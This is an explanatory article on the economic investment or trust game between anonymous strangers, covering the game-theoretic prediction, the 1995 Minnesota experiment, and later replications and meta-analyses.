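# Cooperation without binding contracts or reputation: experiments on investment between anonymous partners

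## What is the investment game, and why should nobody invest?

The investment game is an economic experiment with two strangers, an investor and a trustee. The investor has some money and may send any part of it to the trustee. The experimenter multiplies this amount, usually by three, and the trustee then decides how much of the multiplied sum to return. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced the game in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995), and many researchers now call it the trust game. Loans and purchases paid for in advance have the same structure. One side gives something up before the other has done anything, and both gain if the other side then does its part.

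Berg and colleagues removed the usual protections for the player who moves first. The players signed no contract, and investors could not punish a trustee who kept the money. The game was one-shot, meaning that each person played once, with a partner they would not knowingly meet again. It was also double-blind, meaning that neither the other players nor the experimenters could link a decision to a person. Trustees therefore had no reputation to protect, because no later partner could learn how they had behaved and act on it. By standard economic reasoning, nobody should invest under these conditions, but most investors in the 1995 experiment sent some money.

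### Rules and payoffs

Each player starts with $10. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, describes the original procedure: investors sat in one room and trustees in another, each with ten one-dollar bills, and an investor could send any whole number of them. Call the amount sent x. The trustee receives 3x on top of his own $10 and returns an amount y, which can be anything from nothing to the full 3x. The two then finish with:

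- investor: 10 − x + y
- trustee: 10 + 3x − y

The two payoffs add up to 20 + 2x, so each dollar sent makes the pair two dollars richer, and y only determines how they divide the total.

Suppose the investor sends all $10. The trustee now holds $40, his own $10 and the tripled $30, and the investor holds nothing. What happens next depends on the trustee alone:

| Trustee returns | Share of the $30 | Investor ends with | Trustee ends with |
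|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | none | $0 | $40 |
| $10 | one third | $10 | $30 |
| $15 | one half | $15 | $25 |
| $20 | two thirds | $20 | $20 |
| $30 | all | $30 | $10 |

If the investor had sent nothing, both would have finished with $10. Any return above $10 and below $30 leaves both better off.

The second row shows the break-even share, which is the share the trustee must return for the investor to lose nothing. The investor breaks even when y equals x, which is one third of 3x, so the share is one third however much she sent. With a multiplier of m, the share is 1/m, so if the experimenter only doubles the money, the trustee has to return half.

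### The argument for sending nothing

Economists solve a game like this by backward induction. They work out the best choice at the last step, then move back to the step before it, assuming that the earlier player foresees the later choice. We assume for now that both players care only about their own money, and that both know this.

The trustee moves last. Each dollar he returns costs him a dollar and brings him nothing, since the pair will never meet again. His payoff, 10 + 3x − y, is therefore highest at y = 0, whatever the investor sent. The investor foresees this, so she expects a payoff of 10 − x, which is highest at x = 0. She sends nothing, and both go home with $10.

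This pair of plans is the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing his or her own plan while the other's stayed fixed. Subgame perfection also requires each plan to be the best one at points in the game that play never reaches, which rules out empty promises. A trustee may sincerely announce that he will return half, but a selfish trustee will keep the $30 once he has it, because that leaves him better off. Bohnet and Baytelman (2007), in *Institutions and Trust*, point out that letting the players talk beforehand doesn't change this, because selfish players have no reason to honour what they said.

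The equilibrium leaves both players worse off than they could be, with $20 between them instead of $40. A trustee who could guarantee a return of $15 would finish with $25 instead of $10.

The game differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. Duffy, Xie and Lee (2011), in *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers*, stress that only the trustee has a reason to cheat in the investment game. An investor wants to send money if she expects a good return, and keeps it only because she expects a poor one.

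Cox argues that the prediction of zero depends almost entirely on the assumption of selfishness. Game theory describes how people with given preferences will play, and it predicts zero only when the theorist adds that the players want nothing except money for themselves. If a trustee dislikes unequal outcomes or wants to repay a kindness, he may prefer to return money, and backward induction then gives a different prediction. When people do send and return money, their behavior contradicts the combination of game theory and selfishness, and the experimenter still has to find out which part failed.

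### Trust, sending and trustworthiness

Even an entirely selfish investor may send money if she thinks the trustee might return some. Suppose she believes that the trustee will return half of the tripled money with probability p and otherwise keep everything. Each dollar she sends then brings back $1.50 × p on average. If she is indifferent to risk and p is above two thirds, she should send all ten dollars, because each one brings back more than a dollar on average.

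The probability p is her trust. Cox treats trust as one person's beliefs about another's behaviour, and *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a belief in the trustworthiness of others. Bohnet and Baytelman define trust more broadly, as the intention to make oneself vulnerable because one expects well of the other person, which includes a willingness to act as well as a belief.

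An investor can send money for reasons other than trust. She may expect nothing back and still send $4 because she likes the idea of a stranger receiving $12. Cox therefore counts a transfer as trusting only when it is larger than the amount the investor would have sent if the trustee were going to return nothing. An investor may also think a return fairly likely and still keep her money because she does not want to take the risk.

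Bohnet and Baytelman define trustworthiness as a trustee's willingness to reward trust at a cost to himself. In a one-shot game this cost is certain, because the trustee loses every dollar he returns. Trustworthiness also comes in degrees. A trustee who returns $5 out of $30 has given up money he could have kept, but the investor who sent him $10 still loses $5. The investor avoids a loss only if the trustee returns at least the break-even share, which is one third.

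### What a contract or a threat would change

Berg and colleagues excluded contracts, punishment and repeated dealings because each could lead perfectly selfish people to invest. Without them, an anonymous trustee in a one-shot game lacks the incentives they would provide to return money.

Suppose the two can sign a contract for the investor to send $10 and the trustee to return $15, and a court will certainly enforce it. The trustee no longer has a decision to make. The investor sends the money because $15 is more than $10, whatever she believes about his character. Bartling and colleagues observe that a perfectly enforceable contract leaves no role for trust.

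Real enforcement is uncertain. *More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck 2000) analyses a contract that a court enforces only with some probability. A party who breaks the contract and loses in court must pay what he owes and the cost of the trial. A selfish person keeps such a contract when the probability of enforcement exceeds b/(b + c), where b is the gain from getting away with a breach and c is the cost of the trial. In the example above, the trustee gains $15 from a successful breach, so if a trial costs him $5, he performs only when the probability of enforcement is above 15/20, or three quarters. The investor makes $5 if the contract is enforced and loses $10 if it isn't, so she invests when the probability is above two thirds. Between two thirds and three quarters, she invests even though she knows a selfish trustee will cheat her, because the court will compensate her often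 enough.

Punishment works only if the threat is believable. In one scenario that Bohnet and Baytelman gave their participants, the investor could respond to the trustee's decision by destroying half of his money, at no cost to herself. Under that rule in the $10 game, a trustee who keeps all $40 and is punished ends with $20, so if he were sure of being punished he would rather return $15 and keep $25. But he cannot be sure, because a selfish investor neither gains nor loses by punishing him, while an angry one will enjoy it. The game therefore has many equilibria instead of one. If punishing costs even a dollar, a selfish investor will not do it, because spending more will not bring back the money she has already sent. The trustee knows this, so he keeps everything.

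### What a future would change

Repeated play gives the trustee future investments to protect, but only if the players do not know which round will be the last. Suppose they know that they will play exactly five rounds. In the fifth, the trustee has no future investments to protect and keeps whatever he receives, so the investor sends nothing. Because the fourth round cannot change what happens in the fifth, the trustee would keep everything in the fourth too, and the investor again sends nothing. Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2006), in *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions*, note that this reasoning, called backward induction, extends to the first round, so selfish players never invest.

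Now let the game continue after every round with probability w. Suppose that the investor sends $10 each round for as long as the trustee returns $15 of the $30 he receives, and that she never sends anything again if he fails to. The trustee's $10 endowment comes to him every round in either case and can be left out. If he keeps his side of the arrangement, he earns $15 now, another $15 with probability w, another with probability w², and so on, which adds up to

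15 + 15w + 15w² + … = 15/(1 − w).

If the trustee keeps everything, he gets $30 once and nothing more from this investor. If he returns half each time, he expects 15/(1 − w) dollars, which is at least $30 when w is at least one half. When w is 0.8, he expects $75 from returning half. When w is 0.4, he expects only $25, so he earns more by keeping everything.

If the trustee returns a share s of the tripled money every round, he keeps 1 − s each time, and the arrangement holds when (1 − s)/(1 − w) is at least 1, that is, when w, the chance of another round, is at least s. A trustee will return a third of the money if w is at least one third, and two thirds only if w is at least two thirds. No investor will keep sending money for less than the break-even share of one third, so repetition cannot support investment between selfish players under this arrangement when w is below one third.

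The same rule applies to Engle-Warnick and Slonim's experiment. The investor could send 40 cents, which became 80, and the trustee could either return 60 cents, three quarters of the total, or keep it all. Engle-Warnick and Slonim report that if the probability of another round is below 0.75, a trustee who cares only about expected earnings does best by always keeping the money. They set the probability at 0.8, just high enough for cooperation to be possible. At that probability, games lasted about five rounds on average.

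The investor's threat to stop sending money is believable, unlike a threat of costly punishment, because withholding is her best choice once she expects the trustee to keep everything. But an investor who starts with that expectation never sends anything and never learns whether she is wrong. Never investing remains an equilibrium however high w is, so a shared future makes cooperation possible for selfish players but not certain.

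The later partner can be a different person. *Repetition and Reputation* (Bohnet and Huck, 2004) distinguishes direct reputation, which a trustee builds with one partner over repeated rounds, from indirect reputation, which he builds with strangers who can see how he treated others. Buyers' ratings of sellers in online markets create indirect reputation. If every new investor sees the record and avoids anyone who has ever cheated, the calculation is the same as before, except that w is now the chance that another investor comes along. If each investor sees the record only with probability q, and those who don't see it send their money anyway, a cheat keeps collecting $30 from them. Returning half then pays only when w × q is at least one half. With w at 0.8, at least five in eight of the later investors must know what he did.

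In theory, a population can sustain cooperation even without records of past behavior. Duffy and colleagues describe a contagious equilibrium, in which anyone who is cheated stops cooperating with everyone, so distrust spreads until it reaches the original cheat's later partners. This equilibrium is fragile because one lapse permanently destroys cooperation, and in a large population it requires extreme payoffs.

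Evolutionary theorists care about the investment game because their best-known explanation of help between unrelated individuals, reciprocal altruism, depends on future repayment. In this theory, costly help spreads because the person helped, or others who hear of it, later repay the helper. A trustee who plays once and unobserved will never be repaid for what he gives back. If he still gives something back, theorists have to explain where that willingness came from.

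## What did the first experiment find?

In the 1995 experiment, 30 of 32 investors sent money to an anonymous trustee. The trustees together returned about 90 cents for each dollar sent, so the investors lost a little on average.

Economists already had evidence that people in laboratories do not treat strangers as the selfish model predicts. Smith and Wilson (2013), in *Sentiments, Conduct, and Trust in the Laboratory*, trace the interest in trust to two simpler games of the 1980s. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or vetoes the proposal. A veto leaves both with nothing. In the dictator game, the first player divides the money and the other has no say. A selfish responder in the ultimatum game would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer the minimum. Cox and Deck, in *On the Nature of Reciprocal Motives*, note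 that proposers tend to offer fairly equal splits instead, but a proposer may be generous only because she fears a veto.

Other experiments came closer to investment. In 1988 Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt published a lending experiment in which borrowers could build a reputation over several rounds. In 1993 Ernst Fehr, Georg Kirchsteiger and Arno Riedl published a labour-market experiment in which workers chose how much effort to give after accepting a wage. Berg and colleagues wanted a setting in which neither fear nor reputation could explain a transfer.

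### How the envelopes travelled

The players were undergraduates at the University of Minnesota. Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2013), in *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, later repeated the experiment in Montreal and described how the money moved. Their sessions differed from the original in one respect, since investors also received a $10 fee for showing up. The steps were as follows:

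1. Investors went one at a time to a private area of their room, where each received an envelope containing $10. An investor left in the envelope whatever she wanted to send. She pocketed the rest, along with a key marked with a letter.
2. A monitor, whom the experimenters had picked at random from the participants, carried the envelopes to a recorder in the hallway. The recorder wrote down each amount and tripled it.
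3. A second monitor took the envelopes to the trustees' room. Trustees also went one at a time to a private area and received an envelope at random. Each kept what he wanted, left the rest in the envelope, collected his $10 and left the building.
4. The recorder noted the amounts coming back, and the first monitor put each envelope in a mailbox with the matching letter.
5. Investors went one at a time to a third room and opened their mailboxes with their keys.

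The recorder might see that an envelope went out with $6 and came back with $9, but could not tell who had filled or emptied it. The monitors were there to check that the experimenters followed the instructions, which gave the players some reason to believe that their choices were anonymous.

Berg and colleagues used this procedure to rule out reputation, contracts and threats of punishment as explanations for investment. Players sat in separate rooms, so they could not make a deal, and an investor could not punish a trustee she could not identify. In the Montreal sessions, the trustee had left the building before the investor opened her mailbox.

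Secrecy from the experimenters addressed a fourth explanation, the demand effect: people may behave well because they think the researcher wants them to. The envelopes kept the researcher from learning who had been generous, but players could still guess what the experiment was about. An investor whose only task is to decide how much to send may feel that she is supposed to send something.

Starting both players with $10 also helped rule out a dislike of inequality as the reason investors sent money. If the trustee had started with nothing, an investor who disliked inequality might have sent him a few dollars to even things out. With equal endowments, every dollar she sends and does not get back puts her four dollars further behind him, because she loses one and he gains three.

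### What the players did

The 32 investors chose the following amounts:

| Amount sent | $0 | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 | $7 | $8 | $9 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of investors | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Investors sent an average of $5.16, and the amounts covered almost the whole possible range. Only two investors sent nothing, as the selfish model predicts, and five sent everything they had.

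Trustees returned $4.66 on average, or about 30% of the tripled money. Investors needed a third back to break even, so they lost 50 cents on average. (A summary of the paper on the teaching website EconPort gives $4.56, but the average loss it reports fits only $4.66.) The investors sent $165, the experimenters tripled this to $495, and the trustees gave back about $149. Investment made the 32 pairs $330 richer than if nobody had sent anything. The trustees kept all of that gain, plus about $16 of the investors' own money.

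The amounts trustees returned varied widely around the average. Berg and colleagues looked at the 28 trustees whose investors had sent more than $1. Twelve of them returned nothing or $1, which is roughly what selfish trustees would do. Cox and Deck count 11 who returned more than the investor had sent, giving her a profit, while the EconPort summary gives 12. The remaining four or five returned more than $1 but gave their investors no profit.

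The selfish prediction therefore failed badly for investors but only partly for trustees. An investor would have been wrong more than half the time if she had assumed that every trustee would keep the money, or that every trustee would make her investment profitable.

Returns also varied with how much the investor had sent. The six investors who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, and the five who sent $10 got back $10.20. Together these 11 investors put in $80 and received $94. The other 19 who sent money put in $85 and received only about $55. Perhaps trustees saw half the endowment, or all of it, as a clearer gesture than $3 or $7. But the groups are so small that the pattern could be luck.

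Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021) quotes Berg and colleagues on why the investors' behaviour was puzzling. If the transfers were rational choices, they imply that investors expected to make money. But an investor who works through the game and assumes her partner is selfish has no reason to expect that. Either the investors did not think trustees were selfish, or they did not work through the game, or they wanted something besides money.

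If the investors were trying to make money, they were slightly too optimistic, since they lost an average of 10 cents on the dollar. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that investors have also lost money on average in many later experiments, so people who treated the game purely as a risky investment would keep making bad investments. The loss in the first experiment was small enough, though, that an investor new to the game could easily have expected a gain.

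### What changed when players saw the earlier results

Berg and colleagues then ran the game again with 28 new pairs. The instructions for both roles included a report of what the first 32 pairs had done, a treatment the researchers called social history. The report did not let players build reputations, because it covered other people's decisions and the new players were just as anonymous.

The report could plausibly have pushed behaviour in either direction. An investor who had not thought about the trustee's incentives would now see that many trustees had kept nearly everything, and might send less. Or she might notice that sending $5 or $10 had paid off on average, and send one of those amounts. A trustee might feel free to keep the money because so many others had, or conclude that people who receive $5 or $10 usually give a good part of it back.

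| | No history (32 pairs) | Social history (28 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Investors who sent nothing | 2 | 3 |
| Average sent | $5.16 | $5.36 |
| Average returned | $4.66 | $6.46 |
| Investor's average gain | −$0.50 | +$1.10 |
| Share of tripled money returned | 30% | 40% |
| Average return on $5 | $7.17 | $7.14 |
| Average return on $10 | $10.20 | $13.17 |
| Trustees who returned $0 or $1* | 12 of 28 | 6 of 24 |
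| Trustees who returned more than was sent* | 11 or 12 of 28 | 13 of 24 |

*Among trustees whose investors sent more than $1.

Investing became profitable on average, almost entirely because trustees returned $1.80 more than before. Investors sent only 20 cents more. About half of the investors now sent exactly $5 or $10, compared with 11 of 32 in the first treatment.

The increase in sending was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. The difference in what trustees returned was significant only at the 10% level. If the report had no effect, a difference that large would still appear in as many as one experiment in ten. Most economists would call this suggestive, since the usual threshold is 5%. The clearest change was in the correlation between the amount sent and the amount returned, which was significantly stronger among players who had seen the report.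 In that group, trustees who received more money gave back more, as expected if they were repaying trust in proportion to it.

In the 2015 version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reanalyzed the 1995 data to see whether the report had also made the players more alike. They measured the spread of choices by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of players who made choice i. Entropy is zero if everyone makes the same choice and rises as choices spread out. For the amounts sent, it fell from 3.14 to 2.88, which is roughly the difference between players spread evenly over nine options and players spread evenly over seven. For the share trustees returned, it fell from 3.09 to 2.71.

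Jiang and colleagues report that both falls in entropy are statistically significant, but their test probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It compares the observed fall with the falls that would occur if players had picked every option with equal probability. Entropy varies little between such random samples, so even a modest fall looks unusual. It varies more between samples of real players, who cluster on round numbers. In new sessions in Montreal and California, Jiang and colleagues found weaker and more mixed effects of such reports.

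Berg and colleagues interpreted the treatment through social norms. They drew on the sociologist James Coleman, who held that a norm exists when other people have a recognised right to control what someone does through rewards or sanctions. People can also internalise a norm and reward or punish themselves, for example with pride or guilt, when nobody else can. Coleman thought this more likely when a person identifies with a group. The Minnesota players all belonged to one university, and the report gave them common information about how members of their group had treated trust. Nobody could reward or sanction an anonymous player, so if the report changed behaviour through a norm, the players must have internalised that norm.

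This argument is more convincing for trustees than for investors. An investor could use the report selfishly, by copying the amounts that had paid off, but nothing in it would make returning money profitable for a trustee. If the report made trustees more generous, they must have been generous for some reason other than money. They may have felt bound by a norm, or simply copied what looked usual, a possibility Jiang and colleagues also raise.

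All 28 pairs saw the same fairly encouraging report, however, in which investments of $5 and $10 had happened to do well. If the first 32 pairs had been less generous, the report would have been more discouraging, and trustees might have used it as an excuse to return less. The treatment therefore provides little evidence of how people would react to a bad record.

### What Berg and colleagues concluded

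Berg and colleagues asked whether trust is a "primitive" in economic models, meaning something the theorist assumes, as economists usually assume preferences, and does not derive from anything else. If people trusted others only when contracts, punishment or reputation made it safe, economists could explain trust through those arrangements and would not need to assume it separately. Berg and colleagues removed the arrangements, and 55 of 60 investors across the two treatments still sent money. They concluded that reciprocity is a basic element of human behaviour and that investors take it into account when they trust a stranger.

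They also connected their result to the ultimatum game, in a passage that Smith and Wilson reproduce. They argue that vetoes of unfair offers in that game show that people will pay to punish bad behaviour, and that the investment game shows that people will pay to reward good behaviour. In their view, economists need both dispositions to explain why societies developed institutions that strengthen the tendency to reciprocate.

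The conclusion about trust rests on ruling out other explanations, so its strength depends on which ones the design rules out. Cox and Deck point out that generosity could still explain what investors sent, and that generosity or a dislike of inequality could explain what trustees returned. A trustee who holds $40 while his investor holds nothing will return $20 if he wants equal payoffs, and he would do the same if a coin toss had produced the $40. Reciprocity means that he gives because the investor chose to trust him. The 1995 data cannot separate reciprocity from these other motives, because every trustee who had tripled money to divide had received it from an investor who chose to send it.

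Other evidence suggests that the investor's visible choice does matter. Smith and Wilson cite experiments in which trust games were repeated, players knew only their own payoffs, and play moved towards the selfish prediction. A trustee who cannot see what the investor stood to gain or lose cannot tell whether she did him a favour, and so has no favour to repay. Many economists responded to the failed prediction by dropping only the assumption of selfishness. Smith and Wilson object that the fault could lie in either of two other assumptions of the theory, that players reason backwards and that their decisions do not depend on their past or future.

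The small sample limits what the averages can show. The average return on $10 in the first treatment comes from five trustees. Investors lost about $16 in total, so if one of those five had returned another $16, investors would have broken even on average and the experiment would have looked like a success for trust. The finding that most investors send something does not depend on one or two people.

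The players also had more in common than most strangers, because they were students at the same university. Berg and colleagues rely on that shared membership in their account of the social-history treatment. Students may not be typical of people in general. Smith and Wilson cite a comparison by Ernst Fehr and John List, who ran the game in Costa Rica with chief executives and university students and found the executives more trusting and more trustworthy.

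## Has the finding been replicated?

Researchers have run the investment game well over 160 times since 1995, and investors have kept sending money to strangers. In the largest pooled analysis they sent half of their endowment on average, almost exactly what the Minnesota students had sent. Trustees have been less consistent. They return slightly more than a third of the multiplied money on average, but investors nearly doubled what they sent in some experiments and lost a quarter of it or more in others.

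Few researchers ran these experiments to check the first one. Most had a question of their own and used the ordinary game as a control condition, which also serves as a replication. Others ran the game online or with people who are not students. Close replications, which change as little of the original procedure as possible, are rarer. They are the best test of whether the 1995 result was a fluke, while the other experiments show how far it extends beyond one group of undergraduates. A meta-analysis pools the averages of many studies, which gives a better estimate of the typical result and shows which details of the procedure go with larger or smaller transfers.

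### Repeating the original experiment

In *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History: A Re-examination*, Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000) tried two ways of drawing investors' attention to the trustee's incentives. If investors send money only because they have not thought about what the trustee will do with it, this should make them send less.

Berg and colleagues had presented their social history, the results of earlier play, as a table, so players had to do some arithmetic to see how little many trustees had given back. Ortmann and colleagues compared this with a version that added graphs of the proportions returned. They also used a questionnaire that prompted investors to think about how trustees were likely to behave, which is the first step of backward induction.

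Ortmann and colleagues were surprised that neither change reduced investment, and nor did any of their other treatments. Earlier experiments had reported that investment could fall in this way, but the result did not replicate.

The result makes it less likely that investors send money out of carelessness. It does not show that they reasoned as game theory assumes and then sent money anyway, because an investor who thinks hard about the trustee may conclude that many people are decent. The treatments targeted investors, so they provide little evidence on whether more careful thought would change what trustees return.

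FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, keeps a public atlas of replications. The atlas lists only one replication of the 1995 study, by Ortmann and colleagues, and records it as successful. It omits the many control conditions and a later repetition by Jiang and colleagues, who followed the envelope procedure in Montreal in 2007 and at the University of California, Irvine, in 2015.

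At each site they ran five sessions of nine pairs. Players in the first session received no information about earlier play, and players in each later session saw a report on the session before theirs. The first two sessions therefore repeat the two 1995 treatments, and the other three extend them. The table gives the average amount sent and the total returned per dollar sent, calculated from the individual decisions.

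| Session | Montreal: average sent | Montreal: returned per dollar | Irvine: average sent | Irvine: returned per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no report) | $4.67 | $0.71 | $5.22 | $0.89 |
| 2 | $5.00 | $1.13 | $2.67 | $0.79 |
| 3 | $4.56 | $1.32 | $3.00 | $0.33 |
| 4 | $6.00 | $1.24 | $2.56 | $1.00 |
| 5 | $7.00 | $1.34 | $4.11 | $0.70 |

Results from the first sessions in Montreal and Irvine were close to those of the original Minnesota experiment, where investors sent an average of $5.16 and got back 90 cents on the dollar. The Irvine figures were nearly identical. In Montreal, returns rose after the first report, as they had in Minnesota, and investors were sending $7 by the fifth session. In Irvine, the average investment halved after the first report and never fully recovered.

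Jiang and colleagues suggest that the effect of a report depends on where a group starts, because a good record encourages trust and a bad one spreads distrust. Their own results don't fit this well. In the first Montreal session, four of the seven trustees who received money returned nothing, compared with one of eight in Irvine, yet behaviour then improved in Montreal and deteriorated in Irvine. The players also differed, as the Montreal group included graduate students and a few working professionals. With nine pairs in a session, chance alone could explain these changes, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference between the first and second sessions at either site, in the amounts sent or in the share returned.

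The social-history effect therefore remains unconfirmed. The 1995 evidence for it was only suggestive, and the results of the two repetitions point in opposite directions. The finding that investors send money did replicate. Even in the discouraging Irvine sessions, 34 of 45 investors sent something, as did 39 of 44 in Montreal.

### What 162 games have in common

Johnson and Mislin's *Trust games* (2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. An earlier version, *Cultures of Kindness*, covered 84 games with 11,913 players in 29 countries and describes their method in detail.

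They began with the 262 published papers that cited the 1995 article and found 28 that had replicated the game. A search of library databases added four papers, and two archives of working papers added another 25. The reference lists of these papers yielded seven more, for a total of 64 besides the original. They left out games in which the investor could only send a fixed sum or nothing, because these cannot measure degrees of trust.

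Each data point in the analysis is the average of one game. The share sent is the average transfer divided by the endowment. The share returned is the average amount returned divided by the average amount available, which is the amount sent times the multiplier. Johnson and Mislin gave more weight to games with more players when they looked for patterns across games.

Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) report in *The determinants of trust* that investors sent on average 50% of their endowment across 162 games, and trustees returned on average 37% across the 137 games used to analyze returns. The averages were 52% sent and 34% returned in North America, and 54% sent and 37% returned in Europe.

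Results varied considerably around these averages. Across the 84 games in the earlier version, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) was about a quarter of the mean for both shares. Applied to the published averages, that is roughly 12 percentage points for the share sent and 9 for the share returned. Investors sent 31% of their money in one study and 76% in another.

Some of the variation comes from procedure. Researchers had altered the game, often to save money, and Johnson and Mislin tested whether the alterations went with different behaviour. The two versions of their analysis agree more about trustees than about investors:

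| Feature of the experiment | 84 games | 162 games |
|---|---|---|
| Payment depends on a random draw | Less sent, but not once country is controlled for | Less sent |
| Partner is simulated | No clear effect on sending | Less sent |
| Lower multiplier | Smaller share returned | Smaller share returned |
| Players take both roles | Smaller share returned, but only once country is controlled for | Smaller share returned |
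| Trustees are students | Smaller share returned | Smaller share returned |

Each of these has a plausible explanation. When experimenters pay only a few players, chosen at random, the investor faces a second risk in addition to the trustee's decision. Researchers usually told players that simulated partners were real people, and some players may have doubted it. A person who plays both roles earns money from two separate encounters and may feel less responsible for either partner. Johnson and Mislin suggest that students return less because they are younger, and that young people give less to charity too.

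The evidence for these effects is weaker than the evidence for the averages, because the procedures weren't randomly assigned to studies. Researchers who save money by paying only a few players may also work in poorer countries or recruit different people. In the earlier version, Johnson and Mislin tried to address this by comparing games within the same country, and several results changed. Random payment no longer made a difference to how much people sent, and students sent more than other people, which the first comparison had not shown.

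The earlier version also reported two effects that are absent from the main findings of 2011. When investors had larger endowments, they sent a smaller proportion and trustees returned a larger share. When trustees had endowments, investors sent less and trustees returned more. In comparisons within countries, the effect of trustees' endowments on investors disappeared, but the effect on trustees remained. The 1995 experiment gave both players endowments, which, if anything, would have reduced the amounts sent.

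In the earlier version, differences in procedure explain an estimated 40% of the variation between games in the share sent and about 30% in the share returned. Adding the country raises these figures to 68% and 75%. Some of the increase is automatic, because a separate adjustment for each country always improves the fit, and the 75 games in that comparison came from only about 20 countries. But trustees do seem to differ more between countries than investors do. Trustees returned smaller shares in countries with more unequal incomes or more ethnic diversity, while Johnson and Mislin found no such pattern for investors after allowing for extreme values.

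In their final analysis, Johnson and Mislin found one regional difference in sending, with investors in Africa sending less than investors in North America. They describe this evidence as robust.

### Whether investing pays

The average trustee returns 37% of the multiplied money. When the experimenter triples the investment, the break-even share is one third, so the investor makes a small profit:

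0.37 × 3 = 1.11

In the pooled results, investors get back an average of $1.11 for each dollar they send. In the 1995 experiment, they got back 90 cents when they had no information about earlier play and $1.21 when they had seen the first results. In North America, recipients return an average of 34% of the tripled money, so investors get back $1.02 per dollar, almost exactly what they sent.

This calculation assumes that every experimenter tripled the money, but many only doubled it. A trustee who returns 37% of a doubled investment gives back 74 cents on the dollar. Returning 37% covers the investment only if the multiplier is at least 1/0.37, or about 2.7. If trustees returned the same share under both rules, investors would profit on average only if more than 70% of the games used tripling.

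Recipients probably return a smaller share when the experimenter doubles the money than when the experimenter triples it, since a lower multiplier went with a smaller share returned in both versions of the meta-analysis. Doubling also raises the share an investor needs to break even from one third to one half. Sending money therefore probably yields a modest average profit when the experimenter triples it and a substantial loss when the experimenter doubles it.

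If the share returned is roughly normally distributed across studies, with a mean of 37% and a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, then investors still lose money on average in about a third of the studies that triple the investment.

Investing is riskier than the averages suggest, because many trustees return little or nothing. In the pooled data, an investor who sends $5 gains 55 cents on average, but she has a considerable chance of losing almost all of the $5. Someone who cared only about money and disliked risk would often refuse this bet, so the pooled profit alone does not explain why people invest.

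### Players who are not students

Researchers have also taken the game to samples that represent whole populations, and to people much poorer than American students.

Between 2003 and 2005 the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large survey that interviews the same households every year, included an investment game with €10 for each player and a multiplier of two. Interviewers the participants already knew ran the game in people's homes, and 95% of those asked took part. Gereke, Schaub and Baldassarri (2018), in *Ethnic diversity, poverty and social trust in Germany*, analysed 551 investors from the former West Germany, most of whom played in more than one year. These investors sent an average of 54% of their endowment (€5.44), which matches the European average in the meta-analysis.

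Trustees in the panel returned €4.90 on average. Compared with the average amount sent, this suggests a loss of ten cents per euro, but senders and trustees never dealt with each other. The survey told participants that their partner was another anonymous panel member, but the partner was fictional. The researchers used a 2002 trial run to set the amounts trustees received in the first year. The German data are therefore good evidence about sending but weaker evidence about whether sending is profitable.

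Greig and Bohnet ran the game in a Nairobi slum in 2004 and reported the results in *Is There Reciprocity in a Reciprocal-Exchange Economy?* (2008). Most people there had never borrowed from a bank or a moneylender, and many relied on loans and gifts from people they knew. Greig and Bohnet recruited 270 people from households across the neighbourhood. Each player received 50 shillings, between a quarter and a third of a day's income, and the experimenters doubled whatever the investor sent.

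Investors sent 30% of their money, which Greig and Bohnet call one of the lowest levels ever reported. Earlier studies in African countries had found 40% to 45%. Still, only 13% of investors sent nothing. Trustees returned 41% of the doubled money, more than the pooled average of 37%. Because the money was only doubled, investors still got back just 82% of what they sent.

The most common response in Nairobi was to return exactly what the investor had sent. Greig and Bohnet call this balanced reciprocity, as in repaying an interest-free loan. They contrast it with conditional reciprocity, in which trustees who receive more also return a larger proportion. From their review of other studies, they argue that conditional reciprocity is typical of rich countries and balanced reciprocity of poor ones. The Minnesota data fit the claim about rich countries only loosely, since investments of $5 earned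 a better rate of return than investments of $10 in the first treatment.

Trustees in Nairobi also treated women and men differently. Judging from the averages for each pairing, female investors sent about 13 shillings and got back 14, a slight gain, while male investors sent about 17 and got back 10, a loss of about 40%. Greig and Bohnet suggest that trustees may have responded to need, since the women in their sample earned less and supported more children, but they could not distinguish this from a simple preference for treating women better.

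In the largest of these studies, Kovacs and colleagues analysed 7,236 people in six richer countries (Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States), using samples that matched each country's adult population by age, gender and income. Both players started with 10 units of currency, and the experimenters tripled the investment. Investors sent 60% of their money on average. 5% of investors sent nothing, 40% sent exactly half, and 28% sent everything. Investors in Japan were the most cautious, with 17% sending one unit or less, compared with 6% elsewhere.

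People sent more than the pooled average, although the procedure might have been expected to reduce transfers. Everyone played both roles, which is associated with lower returns in the meta-analysis. The organisers also paid each person for only one of several games, drawn at random, which is associated with less sending.

Kovacs and colleagues report that trustees returned 34% and compare this with the 37% in the meta-analysis, but the two percentages measure different things. The 34% is a share of all the trustee's money, including the trustee's own endowment, and is averaged over every amount the investor could have sent, including zero. Trustees' stated response to an investment of 5 units is more useful. They would then hold 25 units, 15 from the tripled investment and 10 of their own, and said they would return 37% of the total, or about 9.25 units. That is 62% of the tripled money,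 about twice the share returned in the first Minnesota treatment, and gives the investor a profit of 85%.

Most trustees in these six countries returned either 5 units, which restored the investor's money, or 10, which left both players with 15. The rules may have encouraged the equal split. Berg and colleagues let a trustee give back at most the tripled sum, whereas these trustees could also draw on their own 10 units and may have seen all 25 as money to divide.

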